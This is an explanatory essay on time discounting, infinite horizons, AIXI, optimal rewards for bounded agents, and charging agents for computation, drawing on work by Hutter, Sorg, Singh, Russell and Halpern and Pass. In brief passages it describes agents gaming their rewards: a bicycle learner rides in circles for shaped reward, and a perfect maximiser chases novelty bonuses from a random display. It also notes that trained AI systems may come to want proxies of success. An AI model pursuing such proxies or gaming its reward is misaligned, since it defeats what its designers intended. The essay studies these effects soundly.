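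Callender's objection to the weak principle is that nobody can separate time from what happens in it. People age, and they know they will die. Someone who didn't age or expect to die would be so unlike a human being that their preferences would be a poor guide for one. If that is right, it is a problem for Perplexed as well as for Yudkowsky, because there would be no pure rate to set at zero or anywhere else. There would only be reasons for caring about one date more than another, which is roughly where Tyler started. The objection applies less well to machines, since a designer can write γ into the goal of a machine that doesn't age.

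### The go player who never plays

Perplexed's argument from infinity begins with someone who plays the board game go and expects to do so forever. A win is worth 1 unit and a loss is worth −1. Slow games take an hour each and the player wins 70% of them, for an average gain of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units an hour. Fast games take 20 minutes each and the player wins 60% of them, for an average gain of 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 units an hour. Fast play looks better, but both totals are infinite, so an agent that only compares totals can't choose between them.

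Perplexed then lets the player take lessons. A week of lessons costs 50 units, keeps the player away from the coffee shop for that week, and turns 1% of the player's losses into wins. Suppose the player plays fast for 40 hours a week and earns 24 units. The first week of lessons then costs 74 units, including the lost earnings, and adds 0.96 units to every later week, so it pays for itself in about a year and a half. Later lessons cost more in lost earnings and add less. But each week of lessons eventually pays for itself and the player has unlimited time, so another week is always worth it, and the player never plays a game.

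Tyler didn't think infinity was a problem. The agent could maximise its total over T years and let T grow without limit. For the go player, this gives the following results:

| Years counted (T) | Best number of weeks of lessons | Total with those lessons | Total without lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,248 | 1,248 |
| 10 | 106 | about 30,700 | 12,480 |
| 100 | 332 | about 551,000 | 124,800 |
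| 1,000 | 565 | about 6.13 million | about 1.25 million |

Each of these plans is sensible, with the player taking all the lessons first and then playing. But the best number of lessons keeps growing with T, so in any given week, the player will still be taking lessons if T is large enough. In the limit, the player takes lessons every week, wins nothing and loses 50 units a week forever.

Tyler also said that T would never get very large in practice, because physics limits how far ahead anyone can predict and the universe will eventually run down. If T stays at 100 years, the player does well. But if T only measures how far ahead the player can predict, it should grow as the player's foresight improves. If T starts at ten years and grows by slightly more than 1% for every week of lessons, the player will still never play.

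### Comparing infinite totals

Economists sometimes compare endless plans by an overtaking criterion, under which one plan beats another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This criterion ranks fast play above slow play. It also addresses part of Perplexed's argument, which was that nobody can detect a finite difference between two infinite totals. If two plans are identical except that one includes an extra 10 units today, that plan's running total stays 10 units ahead, and an agent can estimate that lead.

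The criterion doesn't identify a best plan for the lessons, because every plan is worse than some other plan. Taking 333 weeks of lessons is better than taking 332, and 334 is better than 333. Spreading the lessons out doesn't help either. If a week of play comes just before a week of lessons, swapping the two gives a small permanent lead, because the player then plays that week with more skill. The only remaining plan is to take lessons forever, which is worse than all the others.

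Some pairs of plans also can't be ranked. Suppose one plan yields 1 unit on day 1 and 2 units on every later odd-numbered day, while another yields 2 units on every even-numbered day. The first is ahead by 1 after each odd day and behind by 1 after each even day, so neither stays ahead.

The long-run average works better for the lessons. If a player takes them in weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the share of time spent in lessons and the share of games lost both keep shrinking. The average approaches 3 units an hour, the most anyone could earn. But the average is unaffected by anything that lasts for a limited time. A player could lose every game for the first thousand years, then start this plan and have the same long-run average.

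Discounting solves the problem more simply. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the best plan is 183 weeks of lessons, or about three and a half years, followed by play. The total is finite, so the agent can approximate it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, everything after the first 459 steps contributes less than 1% of the largest possible total. An agent that ignores the later steps knows how large its error could be, which answers Perplexed's complaint about infinite totals.

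But the discounting doesn't have to be in the goal. A player who didn't discount but had a 5% chance of dying each year would also stop after 183 weeks. Most real agents face some risk of this kind. Tyler hoped machines would become safer, though, and a falling risk may not be enough to replace discounting. If the annual risk of death is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the agent has about a 13% chance of living forever. If it gains at a steady rate for as long as it lives, its expected total is then infinite again.

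Perplexed also considered a player whose skill changes unpredictably. About twice a year a small stroke turns 5% of the player's wins into losses, and about once a year a sudden insight turns 10% of the losses into wins. If the strokes and insights come at random, they justify discounting, although Perplexed guessed, without doing the calculation, that they would not. At a win rate of 50%, strokes and insights each shift the rate by five percentage points a year in opposite directions, so they cancel. From any other starting point, the expected win rate moves towards 50%, closing about 18% of the gap each year. The player's expected earnings therefore shrink exponentially, as if the player discounted them, and their total is finite.

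If each insight instead turned 15% of the losses into wins, the win rate would settle at 60% and the total would be infinite. Tyler's instrumental causes therefore make the total finite only in some cases, and a designer who relies on them has to check each one.

### Horizons for an agent with unlimited computation

AIXI is a useful test of whether some discounting is more than a shortcut, because it has no computational limits to excuse one. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the horizon as the model's only significant arbitrary choice. He considers five options:

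| Horizon | Weight of the reward at step k | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Full weight up to step m, then none | People rarely know in advance how long they will run an agent, since that often depends on how well it does |
| Geometric | γ^k | Someone has to choose γ, which sets a time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps |
| Harmonic | About 1/k | The agent plans ahead only for a period in proportion to its age |
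| Universal | 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs k | K is impossible to compute |
| Infinite | Full weight forever | The agent may put off its reward forever |

The harmonic option uses a power of k slightly greater than 1, so that the total stays finite. At step 100 the agent gives step 200 about half the weight of the present, and at step 1,000 it does the same for step 2,000. Hutter thinks people plan in a similar way, since they seldom look further ahead than they have already lived. An agent with these weights sticks to its plans, because the relative weights of any two dates never change. But it breaks Perplexed's weak principle, since a delay of 100 steps matters less to an older agent. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a discount function that combines such consistency with a growing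 horizon.

Hutter preferred the universal option. Its horizon grows faster than any computable function, and he thought it needed no arbitrary time scale. But a billion is easier to describe than most numbers near it, so the agent would care much more about step 1,000,000,000 than about most steps around it. It is hard to see why anyone would want that for its own sake.

Hutter found a way to define the agent's choice even when its total reward is infinite. The agent picks an action that remains the best for arbitrarily long finite horizons. This rule is close to Tyler's proposal, and Hutter shows how it can fail. Suppose an agent earns l days of holiday by working √l days in a row, and only holidays bring any reward. If it will live for 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If it will live for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. If it will live forever, it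 never stops working and gets no reward, though repeating two days of work followed by four days off would have given it a reward on two-thirds of its days.

Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon mattered. A very large finite horizon might be good enough, or the choice might turn out to be a central problem for planning in general. He suspected that the infinite horizon works in environments where actions don't have such far-reaching effects, but he had no proof. So even with unlimited computation, a designer still has to make a choice about time, which supports Perplexed's view that such a choice belongs in the goal. It gives much less support to the idea that the choice should reflect how much people care about later events, since Hutter's options differ mostly in mathematical convenience.

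Lattimore and Hutter also discuss leaving discounting out, an approach they credit to earlier work by Shane Legg and Hutter. The environment can already include the risks of waiting and any advantage of getting things early, and it can represent more complicated preferences than a list of weights can. This is Tyler's position in mathematical form. The approach works only if the designer rules out environments whose rewards don't fade over time, such as the go player's coffee shop.

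In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later examined whether a real program could even approximate such an agent. A problem is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. They proved that AIXI is not limit computable. A version that accepts any policy within a small margin of the best one is limit computable, even with an infinite horizon, provided that it discounts. The margin helps because a program might otherwise switch forever between two actions of almost equal value.

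*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats limit computability as a minimum requirement for any definition of a perfect agent, since a user can then interrupt the program at any time and take its current answer. Discounted AIXI meets this requirement only if it accepts a nearly optimal policy. Discounting gives the agent a definite total reward to approximate, but no program can be guaranteed to find even a nearly optimal policy and then stop.

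Lattimore and Hutter mention a more practical advantage of explicit discounting. It lets whoever controls an agent adjust how short-sighted the agent is. This has little to do with Perplexed's reasons, since the controller may care about every year equally and still find that the agent does better work when it discounts later years.

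## The case for giving a limited agent a different goal from its designer's

An agent with limited time, memory or foresight may score better on its designer's reward when a different reward guides it. Reinforcement learning researchers seldom give an agent a different reward openly, because they usually use one reward both to judge the agent's behaviour and to guide its decisions. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls these two uses evaluation and guidance. Anyone who adjusts an agent's discount factor to improve its performance is already giving the agent a goal that differs from their own.

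In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) describes a designer who wants a chess program to win as often as possible. A reward for winning comes only at the end of the game, so it gives little guidance to a program that can't search that far ahead. An additional reward for taking the opponent's queen gives the program an earlier goal, even though the designer only cares about winning.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg turned this idea into a mathematical problem, which they call the optimal reward problem:

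R* = arg max over R in C of E[U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩]

C is the set of candidate rewards the designer is willing to try, and R is one of them. G(R) is the agent guided by R, and M is its environment. A history, h, is everything the agent observes and does in one run, and the expression after the bar means that h comes from letting G(R) act in M. U(h) is the designer's score for h, such as the total or average of the designer's own reward. E is the probability-weighted average of that score, and R* is the candidate with the highest average.

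The agent tries to maximise R, but the designer ranks the candidate rewards only by U. R* is the highest-ranked candidate in C, so if C includes the designer's own reward, R* can't do worse than that reward. R* also can't do better if the agent can already maximise the designer's reward perfectly. Any improvement therefore has to come from making up for the agent's limits.

Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment shows how much the agent's reward can differ from the designer's. An agent on a 6 × 6 grid can eat worms in one corner, which the designer values at 0.04 each. It can also carry a worm around some barriers to another corner and use it to catch and eat a fish, which the designer values at 1. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action. It takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg searched for the best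 rewards to give the agent for eating a fish, eating a worm and eating neither, in runs of 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

For runs of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward was strongly positive for eating worms and negative for eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. The agent had time to learn to fish but not enough time afterwards to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward was positive for eating fish and negative for eating worms, so that the agent wouldn't eat its own bait. For comparison, Sorg tried the designer's values, shifted by whichever constant worked best. With these, the agent switched to fishing only when runs reached about 40,000 steps, and even in longer runs it scored about 450 points less than with the best reward.

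### Experiments with limited agents

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran five experiments on different kinds of agent limits. In four of them, a simulated bird looked for worms on a small grid, and the designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten. The researchers searched for a better reward by running the bird with many candidate rewards. They then measured worms eaten per step over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials.

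One experiment limited how far ahead the bird could search. Walls divided a 3 × 3 grid into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another corridor. Reaching the worm could require planning eight steps ahead. A bird with a shorter search often missed it, much as the short-sighted agent in the earlier A/B example missed the payment at step 6. When the bird found no reward in any direction, it moved at random.

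The researchers added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently from the same position. The bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. Repeating an action from ten steps ago would earn 0.9, and repeating one from the previous step would earn nothing. The bonus led the bird to explore the corridors systematically instead of wandering. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, or to one that could search eight steps ahead. It helped birds with planning abilities between those two a great deal, and sometimes let a bird do as well as one that searched two steps further without the bonus.

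In another experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it could see a worm only when standing on the same square, and it couldn't remember where it had already looked. With the designer's reward, it ate about two worms in 200,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 1,200. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the bird got stuck because its model kept predicting food in places where it had found some before. The best reward gave the exploration bonus nearly seven times as much weight as eating, and with it the bird ate about 15,000 worms.

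Two further experiments gave the bird a faulty model of its surroundings. In the Dark Room world, the shortest route between worms passed through a room with two squares that the bird couldn't tell apart. With the designer's reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other side some of the time. In the Windy world, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, but the bird's model couldn't represent the link between the wind and the worm's location. The bird kept trying to push through even though walking around would have been quicker.

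For both worlds, the researchers tried a penalty for entering places where the bird's predictions had recently been wrong. They also added a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried, because every prediction is poor at first and the bird might otherwise avoid everything. The birds with the best rewards took the long way round.

| World | The bird's limit | Moving at random | Designer's reward | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
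|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | Can't remember where it has looked | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark Room | Can't tell two squares apart | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy | Can't model the wind | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The scores are in worms per step. In the hidden-worm world, the comparison agent keeps track of where it has looked. In the other two worlds, it is the best agent that avoids the difficult squares.

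The remaining experiment used a textbook task in which a program swings a jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The designer wanted the program to do this 50 times in as few steps as possible. The program used Q-learning with a coarse approximation of the arm's position. An added reward for the height of the tip helped at every level of coarseness except the most extreme.

These gains are large, but the researchers designed four of the five tasks to expose a particular limit. They also compared each new reward with one ordinary agent, not with the best agent a designer could have built around the original reward. This seems to matter, because in the hidden-worm task the bird that kept track of where it had looked did better than the bird with the best reward. So if a designer can fix the method, that may well be the better choice. The experiments are good evidence for changing the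 reward when the designer can't remove the limit.

### Rewards and evaluation functions

An evaluation function would have been enough for the bird that couldn't search far. If the bird had known how many worms to expect from each position, it could have added that number at the point where its search stopped, and three steps of search would have been as good as eight. Using an evaluation function doesn't change the designer's reward, so a designer needs some reason to prefer changing the reward.

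Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, compared the two approaches in 2011. They showed first that a change in the reward can do anything an evaluation function can. Let F(s) be an estimate of how good state s is, and let γ be the discount factor. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add γF(s′) − F(s) to its reward. Over a d-step search through the states s_0, s_1, and so on up to s_d, the discounted additions are:

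[γF(s_1) − F(s_0)] + γ[γF(s_2) − F(s_1)] + … + γ^(d−1)[γF(s_d) − F(s_(d−1))] = γ^d F(s_d) − F(s_0)

The γF(s_1) in the first bracket cancels the −γF(s_1) from the next, and the other intermediate terms cancel in the same way, so only the first and last terms remain. Suppose γ is 0.9 and F takes the values 4, 7, 1 and 10 along a three-step path. The discounted additions are 2.3, −5.49 and 6.48, which sum to 3.29, or 0.9^3 × 10 − 4.

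Every plan starts from the same state, so subtracting F(s_0) lowers all their totals equally and can't change which plan is best. The other term, γ^d F(s_d), is exactly what the agent would have added if it had used F as its evaluation function at the end of the search.

Researchers call this potential-based shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged for an agent with no limits. The sum above shows why. If γ is less than 1 and F is bounded, γ^d F(s_d) shrinks towards zero as the search gets longer. An unlimited agent is left with −F(s_0), which is the same whatever it does. A good F therefore helps a weak planner without changing a perfect planner's best policy, though a bad F can still mislead the weak planner.

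Other kinds of addition can reward the wrong behaviour. Sorg describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal. When they did not also punish it for riding away, it rode in circles. Suppose that a lap takes the bicycle four metres closer to the goal and then four metres away. With a reward of 1 for each metre gained and no penalty for each metre lost, every lap earns 4. If F is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, the lap earns 4 − 4 = 0.

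Shaping bears on the dispute between Tyler and Perplexed because it puts a shortcut into the agent's reward, yet the shortcut's influence fades with deeper search, as it would if the shortcut were in the agent's methods. With γ at 0.9, F keeps 73% of its weight in a three-step search and about 0.5% in a fifty-step search. The influence also fades as an agent learns from experience. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for agents such as Q-learners, shaping has the same effect as different initial estimates, which the agent gradually replaces as it learns.

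Every evaluation function has an equivalent reward, but many rewards, including most of those in the bird experiments, have no equivalent evaluation function. Suppose two routes of the same length lead to the same worm, and one goes through the dark room. An evaluation function depends only on where the search ends, so it adds the same amount to both routes. A general reward can subtract something for entering the room.

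It is also why such rewards can hold back a better agent. A bird that could tell the two dark squares apart would do best to go through the room, but a large enough lasting penalty for entering it would still make the bird take the long way round. The penalty in the experiment is somewhat safer because it depends on the bird's recent errors and would shrink if the bird's model improved. The reward that punished eating fish does not adjust in this way.

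The extra freedom is useful only if the planner makes mistakes before it reaches the end of its search. If it works out every branch correctly, a perfect evaluation function supplies everything the search leaves out, so no other reward can do better. But planners often examine only a random sample of possible outcomes. Their estimates are then noisy, and choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to favour overestimated actions. UCT, a search method used in many game programs, also averages over simulated runs, and the early runs include poor moves that distort the averages.

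Sorg and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 maze with eight pits, each of which sent the agent back to the start. One planner sampled only two possible outcomes of each action. Agents with general rewards did better than those with evaluation functions at every search depth, and came close to the best possible behaviour. Even with a perfect evaluation function, the planner did worse searching three steps ahead than one, because the deeper search left more room for sampling errors. UCT gave similar results in a version of the maze where actions never failed.

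General rewards may have done better in the maze partly because their tables were larger, with a number for each combination of state, action and next state, while the evaluation functions had only one number per state. Sorg's thesis describes a fairer test on the board game Othello, in which both kinds used the same 64 features, one for each square. General rewards did no better than evaluation functions with a two-move search, but clearly better with a sixteen-move search. With a thirty-two-move search, the best reward and the best evaluation function were about equally good. Sorg suspected that 100 simulated runs per decision were too few for a search that deep.

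### Wants that evolution left in place

An animal's fitness can serve as the designer's score, even though natural selection has no goals. Singh and colleagues define the best reward for an animal as the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments it might live in. This raises the question of why animals want food, sex or play rather than as many descendants as possible, which would seem to match fitness more closely.

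The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argued in 2006 that an agent that doesn't fully understand how the world works will leave more descendants if it also wants intermediate things, such as eating and having sex. An agent with full understanding would do better wanting only descendants. An animal that cared only about descendants would have to work out that eating leads to them, with few births to learn from, whereas an animal that likes food can learn from every meal.

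Fear of snakes is another of their examples. Many people still fear a snake after being told it is harmless. People aren't very good at telling dangerous snakes from safe ones, and someone who tries to learn the difference from experience may die. A fear of all snakes makes up for this. The same reasoning could explain a desire for status, if high rank helped animals leave more offspring in ways too slow or indirect for them to learn, but that explanation would need its own evidence.

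Singh and colleagues tested the general idea with a simulated animal on a 6 × 6 grid. Two boxes could be in any two of the grid's four corners, and only eating added to the animal's fitness. After opening a closed box, the animal had one step to eat any food inside before the food escaped. The researchers tried 54,000 rewards. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the animal's life and held food for the next 10,000.

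The best reward made hunger slightly less unpleasant at the moment a box opened. With this reward, the animal spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, although it gained nothing. By the time the food appeared, it knew where the boxes were and how to get from one to the other. With the best reward based on eating alone, the animal mostly waited beside one box. Some other rewards made the animal open the boxes even more often, but they lowered its fitness because it didn't stop to eat.

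Real animals also appear to value exploration for its own sake. In 1950, Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work on mechanical puzzles for hours without any other reward. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. There is evidence against psychologists' earlier idea that animals might have learned to like exploring because it led to food. Infants explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned this. A learned reward also loses its appeal unless food keeps following it, while exploration stays appealing without food.

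This is good evidence that some shortcuts can belong in a creature's goals, at least when nobody can give the creature a better understanding of the world. But evolved wants are slow to change. Someone who still fears a snake they know is harmless has no mistaken belief to correct, so the fear works more like a goal than an estimate. Trained AI systems may likewise end up wanting something that was only correlated with success during training.

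### Rewards that a stronger agent can misuse

Bonuses for exploring worked well in the bird experiments, but they can lead an agent away from useful information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines what agents would do if they maximised such bonuses perfectly.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent must make an irreversible choice at the start between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the machine's display blank. Playing makes the display show random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows, so watching it teaches the agent nothing about the alarm. An agent that inspects could still simulate the display, but an agent that plays has no guarantee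 of ever learning whether the alarm will ring.

One common bonus is larger for observations the agent has seldom made. In the version that Viteri and colleagues examine, the bonus is 1/√(N + 1) for an observation the agent has already made N times. After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, and its bonuses over 1,000 steps total about 63, compared with about 111 for an agent that plays and varies the display evenly. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises the total bonus over 64 or more steps skips the inspection. They find that agents that maximise a discounted reward for surprising observations, or for influence over what they will observe next, also prefer to play.

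Some rewards avoid this problem. An undiscounted reward for the total information the agent gains about which world it is in will always favour better exploration, provided that the agent considers only a finite number of possible worlds and gives each a nonzero probability.

These results concern perfect maximisers, so they don't show that the bonuses are bad for weak agents. A weak agent might explore usefully because of a bonus and never discover how to collect more of it from a random display. It might discover this as it improves, which is a reason for caution about leaving the bonus in place. A designer who chose the reward by the designer's own score would notice if the reward led the agent to play, but only after trying it in an environment like this one.

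### A reward fitted to one agent

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning advises designers to use the reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A reward that compensates for an agent's limits goes against this advice. The best reward also depends on the details of the agent. In the Fish-or-Bait experiment, the more often the agent acted at random, the more often it ate its bait by accident on the way to the fish, and the longer a run had to be before the best reward favoured fishing. A designer who improves an agent may therefore have to search for a new reward, which means running the agent many times.

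One reply is that a reward may not need such precise fitting. In the Dark Room and Windy experiments, Sorg and colleagues tested each world's best reward in the other world. The Dark Room reward scored 0.0782 in the Windy world, only slightly below the 0.0806 of the reward found for that world. A single reward with rounded weights scored almost as well as the best one in both. These results show that a reward can carry over to a new environment, but both worlds used the same bird with the same kind of model, so the results don't show whether a reward would also suit a new agent.

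Bratman and colleagues offer a better reply, which is to have the system search for a good reward as it runs. They divide the system into an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which chooses the actor's reward. The critic tries to maximise the designer's reward, so it changes the actor's reward when another seems to work better. One version of the critic estimates how a small change in each weight in the actor's reward would affect the designer's reward, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

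This arrangement addresses much of Tyler's worry about writing shortcuts into a goal. The actor's reward is a goal for the actor, but for the system as a whole it is a pragmatic heuristic, because the critic can revise it and the designer's reward remains the final standard. However, each actor in these experiments kept the same search settings throughout, so the results don't show how quickly a critic would adjust if the actor suddenly became more capable.

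The critic also uses processing time that the actor could have spent on a deeper search. Earlier work had mostly ignored the critic's processing time, so Bratman and colleagues compared systems that took the same total time per decision. On a 5 × 3 grid with food at the ends of the corridors, a system with a critic did better if it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, an ordinary planner did better, and a planner that could search eleven steps ahead did not need a critic. On a larger grid, where the planner used UCT and already had a correct model, the system with a critic did better up to about 8 milliseconds per decision.

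The critic didn't always help. In a task where a taxi had to collect and deliver passengers, a critic that chose a different reward for each situation did well when the taxi already had a model of the streets, but badly when the taxi had to learn one. This may be because the taxi's behaviour kept changing while the critic was learning from it.

In Othello, adding a critic nearly doubled the time per decision for the largest search tested. Even so, systems with critics scored better than ordinary UCT programs that took the same time, because the critics let them choose good moves with a smaller search.

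## The case for charging the agent for its thinking

A critic, like any other kind of thinking, is worth having only if its benefits justify the processing time it uses. Standard decision theory ignores that time. In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, considered someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what the person already knows, so the theory requires them to bet on the correct one, even if working it out would cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for this cost without leading to paradox.

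*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) distinguishes two ways of allowing for limited computation. The economist Ariel Rubinstein charged agents for computation, so that thinking more lowered their utility. The mathematician Abraham Neyman limited how much computation his agents could do, but computation within that limit didn't lower their utility. A designer has to choose between these because only the charge changes what the agent is trying to maximise.

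### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), developed a theory of agents that have limits and pay no charge. They began with the standard they wanted to replace. Let f be a complete specification of what an agent does after any series of observations, and let V(f, E) be the expected utility of behaving that way in the environments E. A perfectly rational agent behaves according to:

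f_opt = arg max over all f of V(f, E)

A bounded-optimal agent runs the program:

l_opt = arg max over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

M is the agent's machine, and L_M is the set of programs it can run. V now measures what happens when M runs the program l, so any harm from a slow answer already lowers V. The utility function belongs to the designer and need not appear in the program, so the program can use an altered reward, as in the optimal reward problem.

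Tournament chess shows why the two standards differ. A program could in principle find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but on an ordinary computer it would run out of time and lose, so no program for that computer can play as the perfectly rational agent does. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, 2^67,108,864, so at least one of those that play legal chess must have the highest expected score under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian said they could not yet identify such a program.

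The best program can be found for simpler machines. Suppose an agent has three rules for making a decision. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2 on average, rule 2 takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. A deadline will arrive within the next 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely, and the agent will then act on the best answer it has.

If the agent runs the rules in order, it has no answer until second 2, an answer worth 0.2 until second 7, and an answer worth 0.5 from then on. Rule 3 would finish too late, at second 14. This program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only rule 3 is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, even though rule 3 gives the best answers, and no other combination beats 0.25. On a computer twice as fast, running only rule 3 would be worth 0.455, more than any other combination, so the best program is different even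 though the goal is the same.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that must read each letter's postcode and sort the letter before the next one arrives. The machine did better with a sequence of neural networks than with the best single network. The sequence ran quick networks first, then slower and more accurate ones. At the best speed, about six letters a minute, the gain was about 7%, with no extra computing power.

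### Putting the cost into the utility

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, took Rubinstein's approach and made it much more general. Their agents choose programs, and each program has a complexity, which is a number that can stand for its running time, its memory use, its length or some mixture of these. For a single agent, the expected utility of a program M comes to:

EU(M) = Σ P(s) × u(s, M(s), C(M, s))

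Here s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is its probability, M(s) is the action that M produces, and C(M, s) is M's complexity. Unlike in ordinary expected utility, u depends on C as well as on the state and the action.

In one of their examples, a game, the player receives a random odd number between 2^100 and 2^101, about 30 digits long, and either says whether it is prime or passes. A right answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, and passing earns 1. A program that gives the same response every time is charged nothing, but any program that tests the number is charged 2 for the time it takes.

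Testing the number and answering correctly is therefore worth 2 − 2 = 0. Saying "not prime" every time requires no computation, but about 2.9% of odd numbers of this size are prime, so this answer loses about 27 on average. Passing is worth 1, so the player should always pass. Without the charge, the player should test every number, however long, which is the advice Savage found wasteful.

The charge can also explain why people cooperate when standard theory predicts they won't. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get −3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Suppose they play 50 rounds. Defecting is best in the last round because nothing follows it. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 49, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But in experiments, people often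 cooperate throughout.

Halpern and Pass considered players who use tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. An opponent can exploit such a player by defecting in the last round, which yields a payoff of 5 instead of 3 but requires counting the rounds. If each round has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the extra 2 is worth only about 0.01 at the start of the game, so even a tiny charge for memory makes counting not worthwhile. Neyman had already shown that players with limited memory can sustain cooperation, but Halpern and Pass found the strategies in such results too complicated to plausibly describe what people do.

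This flexibility is also the model's main weakness. As they concede, almost any strategy can come out best if the alternatives are assigned high enough costs. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because switching is a nuisance. That is true, but an explanation that would fit any behaviour gets little support from the behaviour it fits, so it needs separate evidence about what the thinking cost.

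A charge can also leave a game without a stable outcome. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual solution is for both players to choose at random. Suppose the charge is 2 for a program that chooses at random and 1 for a program that always makes the same move. Against a random opponent every move does equally well, so a player gains 1 by always playing rock. The opponent then switches to paper, the first player switches to scissors, and the switching never ends.

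### When a charge and a limit agree

Much of the time, the choice between charging and limiting makes no difference. Russell and Subramanian considered tasks in which every second of delay costs a fixed amount c, as when a taxi is kept waiting. They proved that the best program runs the single rule with the highest value of q − ct, where q is the quality of the rule's answer and t is the time it takes. In the taxi example, ct is the extra fare, which an agent that wants to keep its money already counts, so nobody has to add a separate charge for thinking.

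Suppose a traveller can spend 1, 5 or 20 minutes planning a route, producing plans worth £10, £13 and £16, while a taxi waits at 50p a minute. After the fare, the plans are worth £9.50, £10.50 and £6, so the traveller should think for 5 minutes. An agent would do the same if its utility function subtracted 50p for each minute of thought and had no term for taxi fares.

A charge can even make an agent act as if it had a time limit. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe a version of the prime-number problem in which a right answer earns 10 and passing earns 1. Programs that finish within 2^20 steps (about a million) are charged nothing, and all others are charged 10. A slow program can therefore earn at most 10 − 10 = 0, which is less than the 1 for passing quickly, so the agent will never choose one.

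Both approaches also account for the value of some information that the ordinary theory treats as worthless. A safe holds a secret worth $1,000,000, and its combination is 40 binary digits long. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so by the usual measure they are worthless. But an agent that can try 2^20 combinations is certain to open the safe if it knows those digits. Without them, it has about a one-in-a-million chance, worth about 95 cents.

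The approaches part when the cost in the utility function no longer matches a cost in the world. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent guesses whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. It can read a series of signals, each of which is right with the same probability, and it pays c for each one. A right guess earns 1. Let each signal be right 70% of the time and let c be 0.02. An agent that goes by the majority, and fixes the number of signals in advance, gets the following results:

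| Signals read | Chance of a right guess | Expected utility after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.734 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.721 |

The agent should read five signals and ignore the rest. Halpern and Pass use this to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions.

Suppose the agent has a free evening and a hundred signals to read. If c stood for the value of its time, c falls to zero, and the agent reads them all and is almost certain to be right. If the agent dislikes the reading itself, it still stops at five. It makes no mistake by its own standard, just as someone who finds arithmetic miserable makes no mistake by avoiding it. But a designer who only wanted to save processor time now has an agent that gives the wrong answer about one time in six while the processor sits idle.

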